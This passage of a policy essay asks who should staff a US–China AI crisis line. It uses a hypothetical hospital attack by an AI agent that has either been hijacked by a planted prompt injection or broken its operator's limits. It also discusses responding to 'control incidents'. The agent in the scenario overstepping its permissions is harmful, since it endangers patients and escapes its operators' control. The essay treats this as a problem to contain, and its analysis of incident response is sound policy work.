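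These lines probably survived because both militaries feared an accidental clash. The two sides had also agreed to keep the substance of their Syria talks private, so neither had much to gain by publicizing them. Fear of a clash would also help protect a line about armed drones that patrol near each other. It would give less protection to a line about software from private companies, because silence on that line would not endanger either side's pilots.

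American and Chinese military contacts have picked up again in 2026. Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reports that the Chinese defence ministry counts this as the working group's fourth meeting, while Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* describes it as the first meeting of a group created after the September summit. The Pentagon said they discussed "additional channels" but gave no details. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that naval officers from both countries then held safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The two militaries are also negotiating a memorandum, which would be a sensible place to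 cover AI weapons even if civilians answer the main AI line.

### The hospital call in a command centre

Suppose B's message about its hospitals arrives at A's military command centre instead of the foreign ministry. The duty officer authenticates and acknowledges it within a minute, but the interpreter in the next room cannot tell whether the agent has "escaped" or "exceeded its permissions" either. The officer focuses on the sentence where B "reserves the right to take all necessary measures", because he has a checklist for possible threats of attack.

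He wakes a general, who calls the commander of A's military hackers and asks whether they are running an operation in B. They are not, and the general knows this within fifteen minutes, whereas the diplomat had to leave the question open until morning.

The checklist also tells the general to put some of A's forces on higher alert. B's government, which already suspects A of attacking its hospitals, now gets a reply from A's military and sees signs that A's forces are preparing for something. The general tries to reassure B that the alert is only a precaution. The agent runs on a private company's servers, over which he has no authority, so he calls the cybersecurity agency, as the diplomat did.

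### The case for intelligence staff

The general can say that A's military is not behind the attack, but not who is. Intelligence staff might be able to identify the attacker, because attribution is part of their ordinary work. They follow hostile governments, criminal groups and hackers for years, and can compare B's evidence with what they already know. Many intelligence services also keep discreet contacts with rival services, and can use them to pass on a warning without either government having to admit to cooperating.

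No published proposal found so far would give intelligence staff the lead on an AI crisis line. Karson and Koh would exclude attribution and intelligence exchange from the channel. The argument for intelligence staff therefore depends on their record elsewhere. The best-known examples are American warnings to Russia about terrorism.

In December 2017 the CIA gave Russia information about a planned attack in St Petersburg. Russian security officers arrested the suspects, and on 17 December Vladimir Putin telephoned Donald Trump to thank him and the agency. The Russians believed the warning even though relations between the two governments were poor; the fighting near Khasham came less than two months later.

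The US warning of March 2024 did not prevent an attack. On 7 March the US embassy in Moscow publicly advised Americans to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for 48 hours because extremists had imminent plans to attack. The US also shared its information privately with the Russian authorities. On 19 March Putin dismissed Western statements of this kind as blackmail intended to frighten Russian society. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue just outside Moscow. Russian officials said that the American information had been too general. The Washington Post, citing American officials, reported that the US had named the hall as a possible target. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the text of the private warning.

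### Why a true warning can look like a trick

Intelligence agencies often keep warnings short to protect their sources. If an agency repeats a remark from a private meeting, the people who were there can work out that one of them is an informer or that someone has bugged the room. The agency may then lose the source, and an informer may be killed. So it removes the details that would show how it knows, which are often the ones that would persuade the recipient.

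The recipient has only a claim from an organisation whose work involves deception. It may wonder whether the sender wants to cause panic, shift blame, or watch how its security services react. Putin's public response in 2024 may have been partly for show, but a less hostile government could have had similar doubts.

American agencies have rules that favour warning people, even foreigners. Under Intelligence Community Directive 191, "Duty to Warn" (July 2015), an agency must warn the intended victim, or those responsible for protecting the victim, when it has credible and specific information about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping. The agency can waive this duty in certain cases, for example if a warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources or methods.

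The directive fits AI incidents poorly. An agent that disables a hospital network by mistake may kill patients, but no one intended to kill them, so on a plain reading the duty would not apply. Damage to a bank or a factory would also fall outside it unless it threatened people. Many AI warnings would not need spies either. If an American company found that its own model had broken into a foreign computer system, it could see from its logs what the model had done. The government might have to protect the company's commercial secrets, but it would have no informer to hide. Sending such a warning through the CIA would give the recipient an unnecessary reason for suspicion.

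### The hospital call at an intelligence agency

Suppose that on the night of the hospital attack, B's message goes to a duty officer at A's intelligence agency. She compares the server addresses in it with the agency's files and finds a match. A criminal group that her colleagues have watched for months recently bought stolen access to the company's agents. She cannot be certain, but she now has a better idea of who is responsible than the diplomat or the general had.

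Her colleagues know about the group because they are secretly reading its messages. If B's police act on what she tells them, the criminals may realise their messages are being read and change how they communicate. So her supervisor cuts the reply to two sentences, saying that A's government did not order the attack and believes that criminals did. She would like to ask B for the hospital's logs, which would help confirm the match.

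B's officials have just received a denial from a spy agency, without evidence. They hesitate to send the logs because these would show A how B's investigators traced the agent. The duty officer has the name of the account that the criminals are using, and the company could close it in a minute. But her supervisor wants the agency's lawyers to approve any disclosure to a private firm, and he is still trying to wake one of them.

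## The case for AI safety institute scientists and technical regulators

The diplomat, the general and the intelligence officer each learned something useful about the attack on B's hospitals, but none of them knew what to ask about the agent. People who test AI models professionally would know, because they routinely see agents misbehave.

Triolo suggested that a channel would need dedicated technical staff, based on a guess about what its messages would contain. He told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. If he is right, most messages would describe the behaviour of software. The staff would also have to be dedicated to the line, because testers on loan from other work would be hard to keep there whenever a company had a new model to examine.

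### What a tester would notice

To hospital staff, an agent that has gone wrong looks much like one that a criminal has hijacked. Voluntary guidance published on 16 October 2026 by three American agencies distinguishes the two. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that break the limits their operator set. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. An agent that obeys a command a criminal has hidden in a web page, known as prompt injection, is therefore not acting uninstructed.

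To find out whether the agent was hijacked or malfunctioned, someone has to go through what it read before it acted and look for a planted command. If it was hijacked, there is a culprit for the police to find, but if it malfunctioned, B should worry that other copies may be running elsewhere and could fail in the same way.

A tester would also ask better questions. Many network engineers would start by disconnecting the infected server. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that this may not stop an agent, because it can use several tools and connected services at once. Canceling the agent's passwords and access keys may help more, so a tester would ask B which ones the agent has used. The Japanese AI safety institute, Japan AISI, warns of the opposite mistake, in which responders who cannot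 see why a system is behaving strangely may shut down far more than they need to. In a hospital, that could also hurt patients.

Some reports will be wrong. B might write that the agent has "copied itself onto a nurse's laptop". The most capable models run on servers full of specialised chips and are too large for an ordinary laptop, so the laptop probably contains a small program that sends requests to the model on the company's servers. A tester who works this out will also know that the company can stop the agent by refusing those requests.

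But testing a model is a different job from responding to an emergency. A tester normally chooses the task, controls the computers and has time to study the results, while a responder has incomplete logs and an agent that is still running. AI systems can also behave differently under similar conditions, so even an expert may be unable to reproduce what happened. Some workshop participants feared that agents would fail faster than people could react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, and changing who is on duty would not solve that problem.

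### What the American and British institutes do now

CAISI has been officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions an executive order that requires agencies to use the administration's term "super intelligence". According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The page does not mention a duty desk.

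The Asia Society describes CAISI as the US government's largest store of expertise in testing advanced models, but the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, also has some. Since April 2024 it has run classified tests of whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Its scientists would be useful on a few calls, but most AI incidents will not involve nuclear weapons.

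CAISI may soon hear about more incidents directly. The October guidance asks companies to report control incidents and near-misses to CAISI and an NSA centre, though reporting is voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If companies report, CAISI's staff could know that an American model had escaped its limits before anyone in China noticed, while a watch officer at the State Department would have to wait for someone to pass the news on.

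None of this amounts to an emergency service. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan gave NIST and CAISI a part in preparing for AI incidents, but the work it describes is adding AI to standards and response frameworks, as Raunak and Cihon (2026) explain in *AI Incident Management*. According to MeriTalk, NIST next plans to revise guidance and hold workshops and tabletop exercises.

A night shift would also be expensive for an office as small as CAISI, which receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Staffing one seat around the clock takes at least five people. At the salaries the Pentagon offers its hotline translators, they would cost about $600,000 to $800,000 a year before overheads, or 6 to 8 per cent of CAISI's budget. Scientists who could work for an AI company would probably ask for more. Without extra money from Congress, CAISI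 would have to test fewer models to pay for the night shift.

The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times as much money as CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* contrasts its standing in British government with the way Washington has sidelined CAISI. Yet the British institute is not known to run a night shift either, so money cannot be the whole explanation. Governments set up these institutes to examine models, mostly before release, and that work does not require overnight staff.

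### Who would answer in Beijing

China has no agency equivalent to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. It does not test models itself, but several of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's results resembled his company's (Singer, 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*).

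So the expertise exists, but an American with an urgent question would not know which member to call. Some would be awkward to call. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025. None of the members can speak for the Chinese government.

The CAC can tell companies what to do. It requires developers of the large models behind public AI services to pass security assessments, and it requires those services to register with it. Since November 2025, its rules have also required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, and a national hotline takes their reports. The Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings to reach the top of the Communist Party quickly, because Cai Qi, in effect Xi's chief of staff, sits on the commission above it. Karson and Koh consider making the CAC the lead host on the Chinese side,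 as it has a more direct route to technical experts than the foreign ministry does.

American officials might find the CAC an uncomfortable partner. It also controls what Chinese people may read online, and its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. After an embarrassing failure, the CAC might first try to stop people talking about it, which would be a problem in an office that is supposed to warn foreigners.

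China's plans for AI emergencies are unfinished as well. Karson and Koh note that its 2025 National Emergency Response Plan puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) found that the authorities were still working out concrete ways to prevent such incidents and warn of them.

The best technical candidate may be China's national computer emergency team, known as CNCERT/CC. Its staff are used to incomplete evidence and impatient callers. They also know something about AI policy, since the team and the national committee on cybersecurity standards issued China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The second version, from September 2025, grades risks and covers loss of control. CNCERT/CC also has long experience of dealing with foreign engineers.

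### Engineers who already call each other

Most countries have a computer emergency team, and these teams regularly ask one another for help. In spring 2007 attackers flooded the websites of Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries with traffic from hijacked computers around the world. At the request of Estonia's team, its counterparts in several countries, including Finland, Germany and Slovenia, helped trace and block the machines. They could do this without deciding who had ordered the attack. Russia refused Estonia's formal request for legal assistance.

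Finland and Germany were friends of Estonia, so this case is weak evidence of how rivals would behave. The Chinese team's record with the United States is more relevant. In June 2013 the team's director, Huang Chengqing, told China Daily that it had received 32 cases from the United States in the first four months of the year and had handled most of them promptly, apart from a few that lacked sufficient proof. Washington was publicly accusing China of hacking at the time, and Huang complained that Americans had publicised other attacks without telling his team. The figures are his own, but they suggest that engineers can keep working on individual cases while their governments quarrel.

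This arrangement would work less well for AI incidents. An emergency team that has an internet address and a log can often ask the network provider to disconnect the machine. If the address belongs to an AI company with millions of customers, nobody will want to disconnect it. The useful evidence is the record of what the AI agent read and did, which the company holds and may regard as a trade secret.

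The American side has also weakened. CISA, which has a round-the-clock operations centre, would be the natural partner for the Chinese team. But layoffs and resignations have damaged the agency, and it has had no Senate-confirmed director since the Biden administration, according to TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort*. In November President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio for the post. He is a security executive at the data company Palantir and appears never to have worked in government.

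### Who went to Geneva

Published accounts disagree about whether technical experts from the two governments met at the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, so the talks are hard to use as evidence of how such meetings go. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. That account is hard to reconcile with the Asia Society's complaint that generalists staffed the channel.

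The choice of leaders supports the Asia Society's account. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. All three were policy officials, although "generalist" doesn't quite fit Chhabra and Center, who worked on technology.

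China's foreign ministry said afterwards that the US delegation included the Commerce Department. That department housed CAISI's predecessor, so Singer may well be right that the Americans brought people who understood testing. The ministry said the Chinese delegation included the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the CAC, so it had more than diplomats. The ministry named departments but not individuals, so it is unclear how much any of the delegates knew about AI models.

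Both sides probably had some technical knowledge in the room, with policy officials doing most of the talking. If Singer is right about what the Chinese wanted, better scientists would not have helped, because the two governments had come to discuss different things. A call about a hospital would have a narrower subject, but an American scientist on the line would face a similar difficulty if the person in Beijing could only read out a prepared position. It would therefore help to have the same kind of people at both ends.

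### Joint tests, without China

Scientists at AI safety institutes have had more practice working with their allies. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, launched an international network in November 2024. By July 2025 it had run three joint exercises, in which institutes ran similar tests on the same models and compared results. The third tested AI agents, including whether they would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. The network has since published key practices for measuring AI systems, according to NIST.

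These exercises teach people in different countries to describe a model's behaviour in the same way and let the scientists get to know each other, but they are not emergency drills. China was not a founding member, and no announcement found so far shows that it has joined. The Asia Society says CAISI's staff have not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety researchers, even at international meetings both attended.

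CAISI and the British institute have also jointly tested a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. They found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations, as Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, noted in a letter to the Commerce Department. The test shows that two institutes can study a model and reach a shared conclusion. It also shows why Beijing might not welcome a call from CAISI, whose official tasks include looking for "backdoors" in adversaries' AI and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international AI standards.

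### CAISI's political troubles

CAISI has had a turbulent year, even though scientists might seem safer from politics than diplomats or soldiers. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing The Washington Post, officials had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. On 8 November ABC News found that the centre still had no permanent leader.

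A night shift can carry on without a permanent director. The reason for Burns's removal is more worrying than the vacancy, because many of the people best qualified to answer an AI crisis line have worked for an AI company and may decide not to apply.

CAISI has also lost control over what it publishes. In June, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Later that month, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking two White House officials, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish the research where possible. Cairncross has since lost his post as national cyber director (Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*), but nobody has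 announced an end to the pause.

The pause has not been complete. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and the Kimi K3 finding was public by mid-August. Officials may be more willing to release bad news about Chinese models than about American ones, but that cannot fully explain it, because Khanna accused CAISI of withholding other findings about Chinese AI.

A ban on public reports need not affect a crisis line, because its messages would be private. But if the White House can hold back a report, it can also hold back or soften a warning to Beijing. Chinese officials would also have few recent reports by which to judge CAISI's scientists. In July the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a programme in which federal agencies coordinate reports of software flaws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

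Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politicians alter the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. For a crisis line, it could also shorten the path from the scientist on duty to someone who can act.

CAISI's agreements with companies are voluntary, so a CAISI scientist answering the line could ask a company to stop an agent but could not order it to. This would matter little if the line carried only facts, as Karson and Koh propose, but it would matter a good deal if the other government asked for help. If the line connected CAISI to the CAC, the Chinese officer might be able to promise that a company would obey, while the American could promise only to contact the company.

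### A scientist takes the hospital call

This time A's government has paid for a night shift at its AI safety institute, and B's message reaches a scientist there at 02:00. She has authenticated messages from a foreign government only in a training course. She finds the manual, calls B back on the number listed there, and starts reading the message at 02:15.

After that she is quick. She cannot tell whether the troublesome word means "escaped" or "exceeded its permissions", but she settles the matter by asking B's engineers whether the agent contacts the company's servers before each step. It does, so the model is still running at the company, and the company can cut it off. She advises the hospitals to cancel the administrator password that the agent has been using and to leave the laboratory servers on. Then she telephones an engineer at the company whom she met during last spring's tests.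 He doesn't have to do what she asks, but he suspends the account, and the agent stops at 02:50.

He also reads her the first page of the log. Somebody had told the agent to disable the network, so it did not malfunction. She writes to B that the agent has stopped and that it "was acting on instructions", which is accurate and how her colleagues would put it.

She noticed the sentence in which B "reserves the right to take all necessary measures", but took it for standard legal wording. In B's capital, officials who already suspect A's government of ordering the attack read her reply as a confession. They ask who gave the instructions. She doesn't know, and she has no phone number for anyone at the foreign ministry.

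## Whether one office can hold both the knowledge and the authority

The scientist stopped the agent, but B's officials read her reply as a confession. The diplomat would have caught the problem with the wording, but she could not find anyone to stop the agent. It seems natural to put both in one office with the power to act. The Asia Society argues that neither Washington nor Beijing has such an office. It calls this the expertise–authority gap, meaning that the people who understand AI models are not the people with the power to act.

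"Authority" here means both the power to speak for the government, for example to tell B that A did not order the attack, and the power to make the company shut the agent down. A foreign ministry can speak for its government but cannot give a company orders. The CAC can, but it does not run China's foreign relations, and CAISI has neither power.

### The gap in Washington and Beijing

The Asia Society lists five jobs involved in governing advanced AI: testing models, reviewing them for threats to national security, weighing the effects on industry, dealing with other countries, and obtaining political approval. No American agency does all five. CAISI knows most about testing. The NSA has far more influence and will insist on a say in how companies release powerful models, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for early talks with China. Bessent has the president's backing to lead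 those talks but has only a small staff.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 brings some of these jobs closer together. It encourages developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, so that national-security agencies can run classified tests in coordination with CAISI. The scheme is voluntary and concentrates on cyber capabilities, but officials who had tested a model would already know something about it if a call came.

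Washington also has some power over companies. By June the Commerce Department had used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, fearing that foreign adversaries could get around its safeguards. The department also houses CAISI, so it had both this legal power and the technical skill. But export rules govern who may use a model, and an official probably could not use them at 02:00 to stop an agent already inside a hospital network.

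Authority over AI is just as divided in China. The CAC regulates public AI services, the police ministry handles cybercrime, the industry ministry sets technical standards, and the armed forces track AI through their own system. The foreign ministry lacks the "technical capacity, rank, and budget" to direct any of them, according to the Asia Society. The laboratories that test models do not appear to have the links with security agencies they would need to run classified tests. Xi has added to the fragmentation by dividing responsibility for AI among several senior leaders, so American negotiators may find that their counterparts cannot commit the rest of the government.

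For a crisis line alone, China's gap looks smaller than the Asia Society's account suggests. The CAC can give orders, has a short route to the top of the party, and works with the engineers of the national computer emergency team. The Asia Society describes what a government needs to decide which models companies may release. A duty officer has a narrower job and can leave industrial policy for later.

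### Mistrust or bureaucracy?

The Asia Society also argues that leaders who want to cooperate may still achieve nothing practical because their governments are fragmented. It calls this claim "deliberately bounded" and accepts that mistrust and rivalry remain fundamental. Its main example is the Geneva channel of 2024, whose collapse it blames mostly on the lack of technical staff.

Others have drawn similar lessons from Geneva. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that Beijing greatly limited the substance of the talks by sending diplomats instead of engineers and scientists, and that Washington is repeating the mistake by putting the Treasury in charge. MacCarthy and Schonander base their call for mixed delegations on the stalled Geneva meeting. But all of them rely on the same failed channel, and a single case cannot show whether the cause was the staff or the relationship between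 the two countries.

In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, gives more weight to the US–China relationship. He writes that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or were derailed by unrelated issues. Better engineers would not have prevented that. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, although neither government had closed the gap between the people with technical expertise and the people with authority. The agreement only partly counts against the Asia Society's view, because a statement of principle needs little follow-up from any agency.

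For both the U.S.-China Defense Telephone Link and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, leaders' willingness to communicate seems to have mattered more than the expertise of the people on shift. Staff on the Defense Telephone Link answered test calls, but Chinese leaders did not want to talk in a crisis. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have worked for decades without missile engineers on shift.

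A fairer test of the Asia Society's claim would involve many countries, less rivalry, and some record of why warnings were late. Public health comes closest to meeting these conditions.

### Health officials who could not report

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require each of the 196 states party to them to have a national focal point, an office that reports outbreaks and other events that could become international emergencies. The office must report each event within 24 hours of the country assessing it.

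After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa exposed weaknesses in these offices, the WHO commissioned a study of their work. Researchers interviewed 25 of the 40 focal points they invited, including some from every WHO region, according to the WHO's *Study on NFP experiences of implementing the IHR*. They used the interviews to write a 56-question survey and sent it to all 196 states in October and November 2019. Representatives of 121 focal points replied, 105 of them in full.

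Of the focal points, 96 per cent said they knew enough to discuss a reportable event with the WHO, but more than 35 per cent needed officials in other ministries to clear a notification before sending it. When asked what could affect how promptly they notified the WHO, 41 per cent cited their lack of authority. Nearly 10 per cent had no access to the ministries and decision-makers they needed. After deciding that an event was reportable, 69 per cent usually sent the notification within 24 to 48 hours, and another 28 per cent took 48 to 72 hours.

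The gap between expertise and authority also exists in a field that has little to do with US-China rivalry. This supports the Asia Society's claim, but the same survey shows that mistrust is common. More respondents, 53 per cent, cited concern about how the WHO would use their information, while 40 per cent cited damage to the country's image and 33 per cent damage to tourism or trade. Even if a health ministry gave its focal point full authority, the ministry would still have reasons to withhold information.

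The officials who replied may have overrated their own expertise, and the 75 states that did not reply may have had worse problems. The researchers did not compare delays at offices that needed clearance with delays at offices that did not, so it is unknown how many hours clearance added. An AI agent can do damage much faster than most outbreaks spread, so waiting for another ministry's permission would be more harmful on an AI crisis line.

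China's handling of the first Covid-19 cases is a severe example of the gap between knowledge and authority. In late December 2019 doctors in Wuhan recognised an unusual pneumonia but had no authority to notify the WHO, and police reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues. The WHO learned of the outbreak from public sources. It asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received some on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations call for an initial reply within 24 hours. If Washington asked Beijing about an AI incident reported in the press, it might face a similar wait while Chinese officials found out what their engineers knew and decided what to admit.

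According to WHO's *National IHR Focal Points*, a focal point needs authority "or access to the necessary authority". A junior duty officer who can reliably reach a minister by telephone could meet that standard.

Governments have since amended the regulations. The amendments, adopted in June 2024 and in force since September 2025, require each state to have a National IHR Authority to coordinate how it carries out the rules. Resolve to Save Lives (2025), a public-health organisation, calls the new authorities a pivotal reform that should strengthen authority and streamline decisions. A state may assign the authority's role and the focal point's role to one body or to two. In its circular letter *Nomination of technical focal points* (2025), WHO invites governments to explain to their own ministries what each role involves.

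The amendment puts someone in charge of coordination, but it does not give focal points a right to notify the WHO without clearance. It is also too recent to know whether reports will arrive faster. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and has since left the WHO, so it will not gain experience with the new arrangement.

### Two offices for nuclear accidents

Nuclear regulators have had longer to work out how to bring in a specialist at any hour. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet government told its neighbours nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. That September, governments adopted a convention requiring states to report at once any nuclear accident that could spread dangerous radioactive material across a border. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs the emergency system that carries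 these reports, asks each state for a warning point that can respond at any hour and a competent authority that supplies the technical judgement.

Suppose a reactor loses its cooling and begins to release radioactive gas. The operator tells the national nuclear regulator, which is often the competent authority. The regulator's engineers judge that the gas may cross the border, so they report the accident to the IAEA's emergency centre through a secure website. An officer at the centre checks that the report is genuine and alerts other states.

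In the neighbouring country, the alert reaches the warning point, perhaps a control room that also handles floods and forest fires. The person on shift confirms that the message arrived and alerts the competent authority, without trying to work out what a loss of cooling means. A specialist there compares the report with the wind forecast and asks the other country how much gas has escaped. She can then advise her government whether people near the border should stay indoors.

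In this arrangement, the regulator where the accident happened understands reactors and, in most countries, can order the plant to shut down. The warning point contributes neither knowledge nor authority, since its job is to be reachable at all hours. Governments largely closed the gap between expertise and authority for nuclear plants when they began to license them, so the arrangement is little evidence that a government can manage with the two in separate offices.

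If Washington copied the IAEA's design and made CAISI the competent authority for AI, the watch officer would call someone who understood the agent but could not order the company to stop it. The CAC would fit the role better, provided it could draw on the engineers who work with it.

States may also name one competent authority for accidents at home and another for accidents abroad. The hospital attack would not fit either role neatly, because for A it is a foreign emergency involving a domestic company.

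Good staffing does not force a government to report, either. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. The IAEA asked states whether they knew of a source, and none admitted to one. Scientists later concluded that it most probably came from the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, though Russia denied responsibility. Europe knew about the release only because instruments could detect it from far away. Countries have no such instruments for detecting AI incidents elsewhere, so they depend much more on a government's willingness to report them.

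### The two IAPS proposals

The fullest published plans for the American and Chinese ends of a line come from two 2026 proposals by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, both of which Karson Elmgren worked on. In the earlier one, Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could share an "AI Risk Reduction Center", modeled on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, with a director from the department and a deputy from CAISI. In Beijing, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), or the CAC would lead. The CAC is both a state body and a Communist Party organ, and Elmgren and Koh would prefer it to take part as a state body.

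The CAISI deputy would have less influence than the nuclear centre's military deputy, on whom the post is modelled. The military deputy comes from the armed forces, which operate the missiles, while CAISI does not operate the companies' models. A State Department director could speak for the government and the CAISI deputy could explain the AI agent, but neither could make a company switch it off.

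Karson and Koh avoid much of this problem by keeping the channel voluntary and limiting it to communication. It would carry technical facts about incidents that need an urgent, large-scale response, which could include malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state groups, theft by a third party and unintended effects across borders. Slower problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable, would go elsewhere. In the hospital case, B could use the channel to tell A about the agent, but A would have no obligation to stop it.

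The channel would also exclude attribution, intelligence exchange and general disputes about AI policy. Engineers could then discuss what an agent is doing without arguing about who sent it, as the emergency teams did when they helped Estonia. Karson and Koh would send clearly hostile incidents attributed to a state through other channels. But B's government does not know at the start whether it is dealing with a malfunction, a crime or an attack by A, so it would have to be free to report the facts on the AI line while it was still finding out.

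Three tiers would govern when the two governments use the channel and how it operates. Karson and Koh draw on the distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response made by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. In the forum's slides, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments to help them learn and prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body.

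Sharing research, passing on formal notifications and responding to live incidents would suit different staff. Scientists could share their findings about AI agents during office hours, and a watch officer could pass on a formal notification at night. A live incident would require a scientist, a watch officer and someone senior enough to approve the reply. Neither government has adopted such a plan, but under it CAISI would not need to keep scientists on duty overnight for routine messages.

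The later proposal, by Godek and Elmgren, is for a standing dialogue between the two governments. They would use it to agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange routine information, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee military and non-military subgroups, whose members would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Including companies would be useful because their engineers can often stop an agent without waiting for a government order.

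Defence channels would handle only military AI problems in the physical world, so a military AI agent loose in another country's network would presumably remain a matter for the subgroups. This division could be hard to apply during an incident if B did not yet know whether the agent belonged to a company or an army. The dialogue would write the procedures for a crisis line but would not answer the calls.

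Godek and Elmgren take their model from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 arrangement under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They conclude that the two countries can keep such talks going if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. But China cancelled military talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, including meetings under this agreement and the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, which the proposal would also adapt.

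### One office, two offices or tiers

A government could give one office its specialists, linguists and legal powers. It could instead pair an office staffed around the clock with an expert one, as the IAEA asks states to do. The UN's directory of cyber contacts similarly pairs diplomats with technicians. A third option is a tiered system with separate lines for engineers, watch officers and leaders' advisers, as Washington and Moscow arranged for cyber incidents in 2013.

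| | One office | Paired offices | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | No handover, but specialists must work at night | Quick acknowledgement, then a wait for the specialist | Quick if the sender chooses the right line |
| Accuracy | Strong on whatever the office knows best | Each office can correct the other | Engineers talk directly, but the lines may carry conflicting answers |
| Authority | Strong at the CAC, weak at CAISI | The lead office can speak for the government, but may have no power over companies | The top line reaches the leaders |
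| Political rupture | One decision can close it | One decision can close it, unless the experts may talk on their own | Some lines may survive |

The entries on speed are based partly on evidence. Nuclear watch centres have received messages around the clock for decades, so a paired office should be able to acknowledge a call about AI quickly. Judging by the WHO survey, either design would probably slow down if staff had to ask other ministries before replying. Any estimate of how long a specialist would take to join a call about an AI incident is a guess until governments try it.

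The comparison of authority is better supported, because the powers of the CAC and CAISI are public. Congress could give CAISI the power to issue emergency orders, but without a new law the United States has no single office that could do the whole job. Pairing the State Department with CAISI is therefore the more realistic choice for the United States. China could come closer to using a single office, the CAC, but the CAC would still need the foreign ministry's help with a message that might start a dispute.

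No one has run the same AI incident through different offices to see which made fewer mistakes, so the entries on accuracy are judgements. The hospital case shows how pairing a diplomat with a scientist might help. A diplomat who read the scientist's draft would have asked whose instructions the agent was acting on before the reply went to B, and the scientist could have given the diplomat the number of the company's engineer. But if the engineer had refused to suspend the account, they would still have had to find someone who could order him to.

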